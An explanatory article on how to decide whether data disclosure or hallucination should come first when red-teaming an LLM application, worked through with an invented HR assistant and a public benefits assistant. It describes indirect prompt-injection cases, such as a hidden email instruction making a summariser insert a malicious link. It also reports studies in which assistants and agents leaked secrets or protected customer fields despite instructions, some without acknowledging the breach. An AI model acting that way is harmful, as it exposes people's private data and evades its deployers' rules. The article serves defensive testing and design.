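# Data disclosure or hallucination: how to tell which harm matters most in an AI application, and what to red-team first

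## What disclosure and hallucination are, and what a red team tests

Red teaming an AI application means testing it for harmful failures by acting either as an attacker or as an ordinary user who runs into a fault. Two kinds of failure worry almost everyone who runs an application built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unauthorised disclosure is giving information to someone who has no right to it. Hallucination is producing a fluent statement that is false or that the application's sources do not support. Few teams have time to test equally hard for both, so they need to work out which would do more damage in their own system.

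In one invented example, a company gives its staff an HR assistant that searches the company's internal files. Everyone may read the leave policy, but only a few people may read salary reviews, disciplinary letters and notes on sick leave. In another, a government agency uses the same model for a benefits assistant on its website. Anyone can ask it a question, it answers from pages the agency has already published, and it holds no personal records. Both assistants could leak something or get something wrong, but it would be odd to test them the same way.

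### From a model to an application

A language model predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a stretch of text, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, traces hallucination to this design. The model reproduces statistical patterns from its training text, and those patterns can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the testing-software maker Promptfoo, points out that the output also varies from one run to the next. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

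An application wraps other software around this predictor. When an employee asks the HR assistant how much parental leave she can take, the software first searches the company's files for passages that match the question. It adds the best matches to the model's input, along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the question itself. Fetching these passages is called retrieval. It generally improves accuracy, because the model can work from the current leave policy instead of a mix of the leave policies in its training data, but it also lets the model repeat anything the search can open. An application can also give the model tools, so that the software treats the model's output as a command and sends an email or changes a record. An application in which the model chooses and carries out such actions is an agent, and a bad sentence it writes can be emailed to someone.

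So testing the model alone is not enough to test the application. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's own operations, warns that attacks that work on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that looks only at the model will probably miss weaknesses in the filters and databases around it. The paper's example of how much the setting matters is a model that could help with creative writing or summarise patient records in a hospital, where far more is at stake.

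*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes this point about privacy. A developer can train a model not to repeat private text from its training data, but that does not fix a search function with overly broad permissions. Even with such a model, the company with the HR assistant could still leak every employee's salary.

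Promptfoo sorts threats along these lines, putting hallucination and leaks from training data with the model, and leaks from retrieved documents with the application. This works well for disclosure but less well for hallucination. The benefits assistant may give a wrong answer because the search fetched the wrong page or because the page is out of date, and testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

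Many red teams nevertheless test only the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the field concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and people around them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, found much the same. Practitioners often chose collections of attack prompts because they were large, easy to get or popular with colleagues, and they tended to assess risk for a generic population. Only three had developed techniques for conversations longer than one exchange. A generic collection is unlikely to contain the questions that matter here, such as one about a named colleague's salary or a widow's housing payment.

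### What makes each one harmful

Suppose an employee asks the HR assistant what a colleague earns, and the assistant finds the salary review and gives the right figure. The answer would pass any accuracy test, but it is harmful because it went to someone who shouldn't have it. The same answer would be appropriate if the payroll manager had asked. To recognise a disclosure, a tester therefore has to know who asked and what that person may see, as well as what the assistant said.

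OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports its current definition of disclosure, which is when a system exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* also covers material from a model's training data and one user's details appearing in another user's answer. It adds that developers can instruct the model to withhold certain kinds of data, but the model may not always follow the instruction.

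Whether an answer is false depends on what the tester checks it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose input contains a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct.

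Their definition requires the tester to choose a reference world *W* and a conflict policy *P*. *W* is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. *P* is a rule for which source to trust when two disagree. Each claim *c* in the model's output for an input *x* then gets a value *T*(*x*, *c*), which is true, false or unknown given *W* and *P*. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim.

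Suppose the government raised an income limit in April, but nobody at the agency updated the web page, so the benefits assistant repeats the old figure. The answer matches the page but is false under the rules now in force, and a claimant could lose money because of it. A team that checks answers only against the published pages will mark this answer as a pass.

Claims that the sources can neither confirm nor refute are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues would mark them unknown and not automatically count them as hallucinations, whereas the older research on summaries that they review counted any claim the source did not support, even if it was true. The stricter definition seems better for public advice, because a claimant cannot tell an invented deadline from a published one, and an unsupported deadline can only be correct by luck.

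A false answer does little damage if everyone ignores it. NIST describes the risk as users believing false content, often because it sounds confident, and then acting on it or passing it on. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* likewise treats users' failure to check answers as making errors worse. Reliance means acting on an answer without first checking it, and software can do this as well as people. OWASP's 2026 wording, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes false output that influences an automated workflow or an agent's action.

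Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but the harm they cause has not necessarily shrunk in proportion. NIST warns that as AI systems become more reliable, people may over-rely on them. A claimant who has had nine good answers is unlikely to check the tenth. When OWASP ranks threats by recorded incidents, misinformation is still among the top ones.

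If the HR assistant invents a disciplinary record for a real employee, it has hallucinated and no file has leaked, but the employee may suffer much as if one had. NIST notes that wrong inferences about sensitive matters can also hurt people. The employee is outside the conversation and will probably never see the invented record.

### How the two differ for a tester

Red teaming began as a way to simulate an enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace it from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the opposing side, through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency's red teams of the 1980s. Simulating an attacker suits the HR assistant fairly well, since somebody may badly want to know what the managers earn. But both harms can also occur without an attacker. An employee can ask an innocent question about pay bands and get a colleague's salary review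 in reply. OWASP gives a scenario in which a company loses a lawsuit over a medical chatbot that was not accurate enough. OWASP also describes attackers exploiting hallucination by publishing malicious software under package names that coding assistants tend to invent. However, the person most likely to set off a harmful answer from the benefits assistant is a claimant asking about her own claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team therefore emulates harmless users as well as hostile ones.

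The harms also differ in whether anyone can undo them. If an employee sees a colleague's salary, the company can delete the message and fix the permissions, but it can't make the employee forget the salary. The agency usually has some time to correct a wrong answer about benefits, and it may be able to pay what it owes afterwards. But a correction comes too late if the claimant has already missed a legal deadline or given up a flat because of the answer.

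Waiting for users to report problems is a poor way to find either harm. The person who receives leaked data can see the disclosure but may have good reason to keep quiet, and the person whose data has leaked is not there to complain. A claimant who gets a hallucinated answer is the one who will suffer, but she asked because she did not know the answer, so she is badly placed to spot the error. If the assistant wrongly tells her that she is not eligible, she may never apply, and the agency will have no rejected claim or complaint to learn from.

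A single failure also proves different things. A permission rule should hold every time. If the HR assistant shows one salary review to one employee who may not read it, the control has failed, and the team does not need a percentage before fixing it. One wrong answer from the benefits assistant shows much less, because every language model gets some answers wrong. What the team needs is the rate of error on questions that matter, over many questions and repeated runs. (An error that comes back every time, such as the outdated income limit, is a fault that someone can fix directly.)

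In both cases, finding no failures is only weak evidence that there are none. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, a tester who makes a hundred independent attempts still has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leak (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

### Risk, and why prompt injection is not a harm

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines the risk of a harmful event as a function of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In its simplest form this is a multiplication:

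expected loss = likelihood × severity

The harms a deployment can cause, each with its likelihood and severity, make up its risk profile, and the harm with the largest expected loss is the dominant one. Likelihood and severity both depend on the deployment. The benefits assistant has no personnel files, so it cannot disclose one whatever the model does, though claimants may type private details into it. The HR assistant can give a wrong answer about leave, but an employee can often ask the HR department before acting on it. NIST also cautions that an organisation deploying someone else's model may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer did not consider.

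This is a reason to be wary of general advice about priorities. Promptfoo reports that most teams it talks to find it most productive to focus on technical security weaknesses, because the model's own problems are improving and tend to have less impact. That focus is sensible for the HR assistant, but a team testing the benefits assistant would spend most of its effort looking for data that the system does not hold.

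Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as ordinary language, with no firm barrier between instructions and other text. The injection is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when the attacker hides it in something the model will read. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary, and the victim clicks it. The harm depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware, so their scheme for recording findings lists the technique, the weakness and the impact separately.

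The same trick would cause different harms in the two deployments. A hidden line in a shared document might get the HR assistant to add salary figures to a summary for someone who isn't allowed to see them, which would be disclosure. A hidden line in a page that the benefits assistant reads might make it give claimants a false deadline, and the harm would be whatever they lose by relying on it. An injection can also succeed completely and do almost no harm, as when a visitor talks the benefits assistant into writing a rude poem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang connect indirect injection with six of the eight security objectives they use, including confidentiality and the correctness of outputs.

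OWASP's list for 2026 nevertheless puts prompt injection first, disclosure second and misinformation seventh. OWASP (2026) based the ranking on thousands of real incidents and on practitioners' judgement, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that few clean cases become public. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare. Either way, a team that used the ranking as its test plan would be comparing prompt injection, which is a way of causing harm, with disclosure and misinformation, which are harms it can lead to. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working back to the ways of causing it, which means first asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

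## Map what the system can reach and where its output goes

An application can disclose only information it holds or can fetch, and can mislead only the people and software that receive its output. So a team can learn a lot about the application's risks by mapping the system before anyone writes a test prompt.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment with six entries:

*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

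*M* is the model. *C* is the context, which includes the hidden instructions and the software that assembles the model's input. *D* is the set of data sources the system can open, and *T* is its tools and connections to other software. *A* is the authority people have given the system to act for them. *H* is human oversight, including what staff do after something goes wrong. The HR assistant and the benefits assistant have the same *M* but differ in almost everything else.

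| Entry | HR assistant | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general language model, with no extra training on company files | The same model |
| Context | Developer's instructions, the conversation so far, passages from internal files | Developer's instructions, the conversation so far, passages from the agency's website |
| Data | Leave policy, salary reviews, disciplinary letters, sick-leave notes | Published pages only |
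| Tools | File search, email drafting | Page search |
| Authority | Opens files for the employee, who sends any email herself | Cannot decide or change a claim |
| Oversight | HR staff answer queries and fix permissions | Staff update the pages, but nobody checks an answer before the claimant reads it |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the risks most urgent where private data, untrusted content and external actions come together. The HR assistant has some of each: it can open salary reviews, it reads shared documents that many employees can edit, and it writes emails, though for now an employee still has to press send. If the company let the assistant send emails itself, only the authority entry would change, but an employee would no longer have the chance to stop a bad draft.

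The six entries come from a security paper, and none records who will believe the output. In their table of typical deployments, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate an assistant that works with private documents as high priority and a public chatbot without tools as medium, because the chatbot reaches many people but has limited effects outside the chat. That reasoning leaves out the claimant who misses a deadline because of what the chatbot told her. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do tell teams to adjust the ratings for the sensitivity of the domain, and the benefits assistant needs that adjustment. The map should also have a line for each place the output goes, such as the asker's screen, an email to a third person, another program or a log.

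### Where information can escape

In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that few state exactly which kind of leak they protect against. The kind matters because a fix for one leak may not stop another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that training the model does not fix the search, and that a permission check on files does not protect a password that a developer has typed into the hidden instructions. A team therefore has to check each possible source of a leak separately.

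| Where the information sits | Who could receive it | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any user, if the model repeats text from its original training | Removing duplicates and personal details before training; testing for memorised text |
| Fine-tuning data (the organisation's own documents, used to train the model further) | Everyone who may use the fine-tuned model | Giving the model only to people who may read all of those documents |
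| Hidden instructions | Any user who gets the model to repeat them | Keeping passwords and private data out of them |
| Retrieved documents | The asker, and anyone the answer is sent to | Checking permissions before the search |
| Memory and chat history | A later user, or the same user in front of a different audience | Separating memory by user and task; setting expiry dates |
| Tool results and tool calls | Whoever runs the service at the other end | Checking each field against its purpose and destination before sending |
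| Logs and stored answers | Engineers, support staff, intruders, sometimes later users | Redaction, restricted access, early deletion |
| Outside providers | The company hosting the model, its resellers, anyone who breaks into either | Choosing the host directly, removing secrets first, or running the model in-house |

For the HR assistant, the retrieved documents matter most because the search can return files the employee isn't allowed to open. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the company's files into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. A question about pay will therefore match the salary reviews no matter who asks it, unless the developer has added a permission check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend checking permissions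 before the search, so that a document the employee may not open cannot influence the results. They also recommend keeping source and sensitivity labels attached to each passage after the software cuts up the file.

Most of the protections that Bodea and colleagues found for stored documents redact or disguise personal details. Researchers have paid much less attention to unauthorised people inside the organisation. The HR assistant needs protection against these insiders more than it needs redaction. The payroll manager needs the real names and figures, so the company can't redact or disguise them, and her colleagues are the people most likely to see something they shouldn't.

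The benefits assistant has a shorter list, but it still includes whatever claimants type in. Some will enter their income, their illnesses or their immigration status whether or not the agency asks. Those details end up in the conversation logs, and perhaps in a store of past answers that the software reuses to save time. Bodea and colleagues warn that another user could later retrieve a stored prompt or answer, even by accident. The agency can avoid most of this risk by deleting conversations early and never reusing one claimant's answer for another.

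Flaws of these kinds have turned up in products that many companies use. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a November 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. The paper gives this as an example of leakage in routine use, without an attack. Other flaws need an attacker. In October 2025 a researcher told Microsoft about a weakness in Copilot that may have let outsiders use prompt injection to steal data, including emails, according to Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025). *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Willison had admired the tool because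 its design guards against the theft of private data.

Air Force Times also quotes OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. In the same article, Liav Caspi, co-founder of Legit Security, says organisations should limit what an assistant can reach because they cannot fully prevent the attack. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Rich Harang of Nvidia telling a conference that year that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." The map should therefore include every file the search can open, even those nobody expects the assistant to need.

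### A rule for what may enter an answer

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a system check permissions before it passes any document to the model. A document may enter the model's input only if everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to read it. That includes the person asking and anyone who will receive the result, such as the recipients of an email.

At the company with the HR assistant, Priya runs payroll, Tom manages a team, and Dana works for Tom. All three may read the leave policy. Priya and Tom may read the team's salary review. Priya and Dana may read the note about Dana's sick leave.

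| What happens | People involved | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks a question | Dana | Leave policy, sick-leave note |
| Tom asks a question | Tom | Leave policy, salary review |
| Priya asks a question | Priya | All three documents |
| Priya drafts an email to Tom | Priya, Tom | Leave policy, salary review |
| Priya drafts an email to Dana | Priya, Dana | Leave policy, sick-leave note |
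| Priya drafts an email to both | Priya, Tom, Dana | Leave policy |

A system that checked only Priya's permissions would let the assistant use all three documents in her email to Tom, including the one about Dana's health. If a document fails the rule's test while Priya is reviewing a draft, the assistant can ask for her explicit consent to use it. An assistant that sends emails without review has to leave the document out.

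The rule is stricter for fine-tuning because nobody can remove a document from a trained model for a single question. Only Priya could use a model fine-tuned on all three documents, and a model for everybody could be trained only on the leave policy. Bhatt and colleagues represent the choice as a graph, with a line from each document to each person who may read it. They look for the biclique with the most lines, where a biclique is a group of people and a group of documents in which every person may read every document. Priya with all three documents gives three lines, as do all three people with the leave policy. Priya and Tom with the leave policy and the salary review give four, as do Priya and Dana with the leave policy and the sick-leave note. Both of these four-line choices still leave out one person and one document.

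In a large company, finding the exact best group takes too much computation. The paper describes a shortcut. For each access list the company already has, it collects every document that everyone on the list can read, then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. Microsoft sells a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

The three-person example also shows how the rule can make a system less useful. A model for the whole company can learn only from what everyone in the company may read, which may exclude most of the documents that would make it worth training. Training one model per person would avoid this, but Bhatt and colleagues consider it far too expensive. If someone involved is outside the company, there may be no fine-tuned model that everyone is allowed to use, in which case the system must use a general public one.

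Bhatt and colleagues consider simpler protections useful but unable to guarantee anything. An input filter looks for malicious instructions, but the user's manager and an outsider can ask for a project's revenue in identical words, and the requests differ only in who will get the answer. An output filter looks for recognisable items such as account numbers, but a model can paraphrase a confidential plan or give a figure in a form that looks like something else. The filter also generally has no record of what the recipient may read. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, still permits some leakage. It also protects single records, whereas a company may need to hide everything its HR department has written about a reorganisation, and stretching the method that far would ruin the model.

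They are right that a filter which usually works is no guarantee. But their own guarantee is only as reliable as the access lists, which they acknowledge can contain mistakes and change over time. If someone has left a folder of salary reviews open to the whole company, the rule will allow the assistant to quote them to any employee. The assistant has not broken any permission, but it has made the mistake much easier to find. A team should therefore check the lists before testing whether the assistant obeys them.

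### How often assistants leak

Instead of enforcing permissions, many developers simply tell the model to be discreet. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how well that works. The researchers used a language model to invent four communities with 48 people and almost 32,000 documents, including chats, emails, blog posts and purchase histories. Some documents contained secrets, such as plans for a surprise party, and the researchers recorded who was allowed to know each one. Each person had an assistant that could search all of their documents and answered other people on their behalf. A second model then played an acquaintance and tried to learn a secret in up to ten exchanges, by asking outright or steering the conversation towards a related subject.

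Averaged over five models, the search fetched a document containing a secret that the acquaintance had no right to know in 62.8 per cent of exchanges. The assistants revealed a secret in 15.8 per cent of conversations. Dividing the second figure by the first does not give the chance that a fetched secret leaks, because one counts conversations and the other counts exchanges. Indirect questions drew out secrets almost as often as direct ones (15.3 per cent against 16.3), which suggests that an innocent question about a related subject could also cause a leak.

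When the researchers added an instruction to protect the user's secrets, leaks fell to 5.1 per cent of conversations. But under direct questioning, leaks from one of the five models, Kimi-K2, rose from 14.6 to 18.1 per cent. With the instruction, the assistants also wrongly withheld secrets from people entitled to them less often, about 28 per cent of the time instead of about 36. The instruction hardly changed the search, which still fetched forbidden documents in 62.3 per cent of exchanges.

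These people and their secrets are invented, and the models date from 2025, so today's models may well leak less. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete revelations, and a partial one can also do harm, as when an employee learns that a colleague earns "a bit over 80,000". For the HR assistant, the gap between the search and answer rates is more useful than either rate alone. A tester who read only the answers would see leaks fall by two thirds and might not notice that the search was fetching forbidden documents as often as before. A permission check before the search should reduce those fetches to zero, which a team can verify from the record of what the search returned.

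Harm can also occur in output that no user sees. When an agent uses a tool, the model writes a structured request with named fields, and many applications show the user only a summary of it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested what models put in those fields. The researchers asked five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic, to prepare information for a product offer. Each model could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but was not supposed to pass on any of these details for this task. The researchers varied how explicitly the instructions prohibited this (four levels) and how strongly other text in the input claimed that the details were required (six levels). Each model went through all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions.

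In 60 of the 120 sessions, the request contained at least one of the four protected details, and those requests contained more than three on average. The instructions mentioned a restriction in 90 of the sessions, and in 40 of those the request still included at least one protected detail.

| Restriction in the instructions | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None stated | 20 of 30 |
| General advice to share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
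| Explicit ban on the four details | 14 of 30 |
| Ban tied to purpose and destination, placed above any conflicting text | 8 of 30 |

With the strictest wording, the two DeepSeek models did not leak, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Dong and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these results, because they tested each model only once on each combination and used the same task in every session. They captured the requests on their own machine instead of sending them, so they measured attempted disclosures, which a real application could still have blocked.

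Their results are a good reason to inspect the requests themselves. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions without writing anything that acknowledged breaking a rule, so a monitor that watched only for such admissions would have missed every one. The study also shows a limit of permission lists, since the model was allowed to see the customer's income but not to send it to this service for this purpose. Dong and colleagues built a checker that compares each field with its permitted purpose and destination before the request goes out. In a small trial, it blocked all 21 forbidden requests and let through the three permitted ones, but it recognises only exact values and conversions registered in advance, so it would miss a paraphrase.

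### What happens at the provider

Unless an organisation runs the model on its own machines, every question and every retrieved passage goes to another company. The permission rule doesn't cover this, because it treats only users as parties to the exchange. The HR assistant could follow every access list and still send salary reviews to a host that stores them carelessly.

HD Moore and his team at the security firm Dragos tested where prompts end up. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that between July and November 2026 they sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web links. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that each secret went into only one request to one provider, so the team could trace any secret that was used back to its prompt.

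Secrets leaked from at least three hosting companies that intruders had apparently broken into. The intruders took hundreds of fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Cybernews reports that resellers in a marketplace for AI services could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features, without breaking into anything. According to UA.News, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. A visit to a link shows that something processed the prompt's text, but doesn't prove that a person read it. However, one planted link later appeared in an internal company chat in China.

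The study shows that these leaks happen, but it doesn't give a rate that a team could apply to its own provider. Much of the leakage occurred in chains of intermediaries, where a customer may not know which company runs the model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many hosts, said the breach had not involved its own systems. It removed three providers and took 125 connections off its list of those that keep no data, some only as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Moore says "a privacy flag only binds the first hop" and advises running the model in-house where possible and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider.

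Even direct contracts differ in what they let a company keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Google changed its terms for models on its Vertex cloud service on October 18, 2026, and may now keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety filters flag them. According to OpenRouter's documentation, this falls short of strict zero retention. A prompt about an employee's disciplinary case might well contain language that a safety filter flags. So the map should name each company that handles the text, what it may keep, and for how long.

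### What retrieval does to both harms

Retrieval makes some hallucinations less likely, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that systems often treat retrieved text as evidence even when it is out of date or planted by an attacker. The benefits assistant gains a lot from retrieval with little privacy risk, since everything it fetches is already public, but somebody has to keep those pages up to date. The HR assistant uses the same search to find the parental leave policy that it can use to open a disciplinary letter. The company could split that search in two, with policies open to everyone and personal files open only to staff whose work requires them.

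*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) found no evidence that retrieval also makes it easier to extract private text that a model memorised in its original training. The researchers took three open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron, and tried to make them reveal email addresses and phone numbers in conversations of ten exchanges. When retrieval was switched on, it supplied Wikipedia passages that contained none of those details. The researchers counted a detail as leaked only if it was not already in the model's input. In the main experiment, between 29 and 53 per cent of apparent leaks were copied from the input, and an audit without this check would have wrongly attributed them to memorisation.

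Retrieval reduced these leaks by 74 to 83 per cent when the software cleared the conversation after each exchange, and by 26 to 38 per cent when it kept the whole conversation. The researchers also tried three attacks that build up over several exchanges, including one designed to exploit the search. They ran each attack on each model three times with different random seeds and compared leakage with and without retrieval. Leakage was clearly lower with retrieval in 19 of the 27 comparisons and clearly higher in none.

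This reduction should not count as a privacy protection, because it came mostly from having extra text in the input. When the software cleared the history, random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced nearly all of the reduction. Chat history also undid much of it, which a test made of single questions would have missed. With retrieval on, the models leaked 3.6 to 4.9 times as much when they could see the earlier conversation, and keeping just one previous exchange brought leakage back to roughly the full level.

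Khaderi and colleagues needed models whose training data is public, so they used small, older ones that had not been trained as chat assistants. More importantly for the HR assistant, their search had no private data to find. PrivacyBench shows how different the results are when the search can reach private data. The company has not trained its model on personnel files, so the salary reviews can leak through the search but not through the model's weights, and the team should spend its time on the search.

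Protecting the documents can also make the answers worse. Bodea and colleagues list fetching fewer passages and requiring a closer match to the question among the ways to limit exposure. Either could remove the passage needed for a correct answer. A permission check has a similar effect. If an employee asks what a colleague earns and the check withholds the salary review, the assistant should reply that it cannot answer. But the model may make up a plausible figure instead, and the employee would have no way of knowing.

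## Work out what a wrong answer would lead to

An employee who gets an invented figure for a colleague's pay may soon forget it, or she may resign over it. The model made the same error either way, so the company can't estimate the harm from an error rate alone. A false answer does harm only if four things happen: the model produces it, someone relies on it, nobody catches it in time, and a loss follows.

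Each step has its own probability, given that the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(false) × P(relied on) × P(not caught) × P(loss follows)

Suppose a company runs two tools that each give 10,000 answers a month (all the numbers here are invented). Marketing staff use the first to brainstorm, and 20 per cent of its answers contain something false. Staff treat these 2,000 answers as raw ideas and act on only 20 without checking. Colleagues catch 18 of those, and one of the other two costs the company money. The second tool tells customers about refunds, and only 2 per cent of its answers are false. Customers act on 160 of those 200 answers, staff catch 16 in time, and half of the remaining 144 lead to a loss. The refund tool has a tenth of the error rate but causes 72 times as many losses, and this comparison doesn't account for the size of each loss.

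### The same error in five uses

| Use | Who might rely on a false answer | Who could catch it in time | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Few people, since the user expects to discard most ideas | The user | Wasted time |
| Customer policy | A customer who trusts the company's own website | Staff, if the customer happens to ask them | A purchase she would not have made, a missed refund |
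| Legal research | A lawyer, or someone without one | Anyone who looks up the case | A fine, a suspension, a lost case |
| Clinical summary | A doctor without time to read the full record | A colleague, a pharmacist or the patient | The wrong treatment |
| Code | A developer, or a program that runs the code | Automated tests, for some errors | Corrupted data, malicious software |

Clinical summaries are probably the hardest of these to check. A doctor asks for a summary to avoid reading the whole record, so it saves her time only if she relies on it. A summary can also be dangerous even if everything in it is true. If it leaves out a penicillin allergy, it may still pass a test for hallucination, and the doctor can't tell from the summary that the allergy is missing.

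Coding errors often show up quickly, because a program that calls a non-existent function usually stops the first time someone runs it. But a program that rounds benefit payments the wrong way may run for years before anyone notices.

The benefits assistant belongs with customer policy, since claimants have good reason to trust a government website.

### How often models are wrong

Published hallucination rates for 2026 range from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the testers asked and counted.

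Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields including business, health, law and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. In November 2026 the lowest rates were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 per cent for Command A+. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often it is wrong overall.

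The test's other scores can be used to work out how often some of the models were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 22 per cent of all questions wrong and did not fully answer the other 10 per cent. The test would put its hallucination rate at about 69 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 per cent of questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, with about 59 per cent right and under 5 per cent wrong.

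So the model that knew the most also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A team might reasonably prefer it for brainstorming, but the more cautious model looks better for the benefits assistant, because a claimant who hears "I don't know" can ring the agency. Overall rankings can hide this difference. When Claude Fable 5 set a record on the test in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the score to accuracy rather than a low number of hallucinations.

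The 22 per cent error rate is not a good estimate for either assistant. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, and it measures what a model can recall, whereas both assistants answer from documents. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that is closer to their work. Models summarise articles from a private collection, and the leaderboard measures whether each summary is consistent with its article. The benefits assistant's outdated income limit would still pass, because it matches the document it came from.

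Professional products that use retrieval also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Vendors may have improved their products since then, but even a much lower rate would matter to a lawyer who files what the tool writes.

Longer documents are also more likely to contain a false statement. If each statement in a memo has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a memo with 40 statements has about a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one false statement (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). A lawyer who must sign the whole memo needs the 33 per cent figure, though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 1 per cent figure. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which a document with one material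 hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

Tests of code show that the choice of what to count can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers from each of five models and checked whether the software packages they named exist. As a share of all packages named, nonexistent ones were most common for GPT-5.4-mini, at 5.0 per cent, and least common for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 3.6. As a share of all answers, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest error rate, at 2.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 3.4. This is mainly because GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts, and each refusal counted as an answer without an error. Without the refusals, its rate would be about 3.1 per cent. Progress has also been slow by this measure, as the best of these models was practically level with GPT-4 Turbo, which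 had the lowest rate in an earlier study of models from 2024.

Those rates are far lower than the ones in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which gave 17 models 270 prompts naming packages or functions that do not exist. A good answer would point this out, but the models treated the name as real in 94 per cent of the prompts about packages for npm, the main library of JavaScript code, and 33 per cent of those about Java functions. Even the largest models failed on 87 and 15 per cent respectively. All 17 models failed on eleven of the prompts, and no model failed on another ten.

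Claimants will also ask questions with false premises, such as how to apply for a grant that the government abolished last year. You can't tell much about how the benefits assistant will answer these from its average score on ordinary questions.

### The Air Canada chatbot

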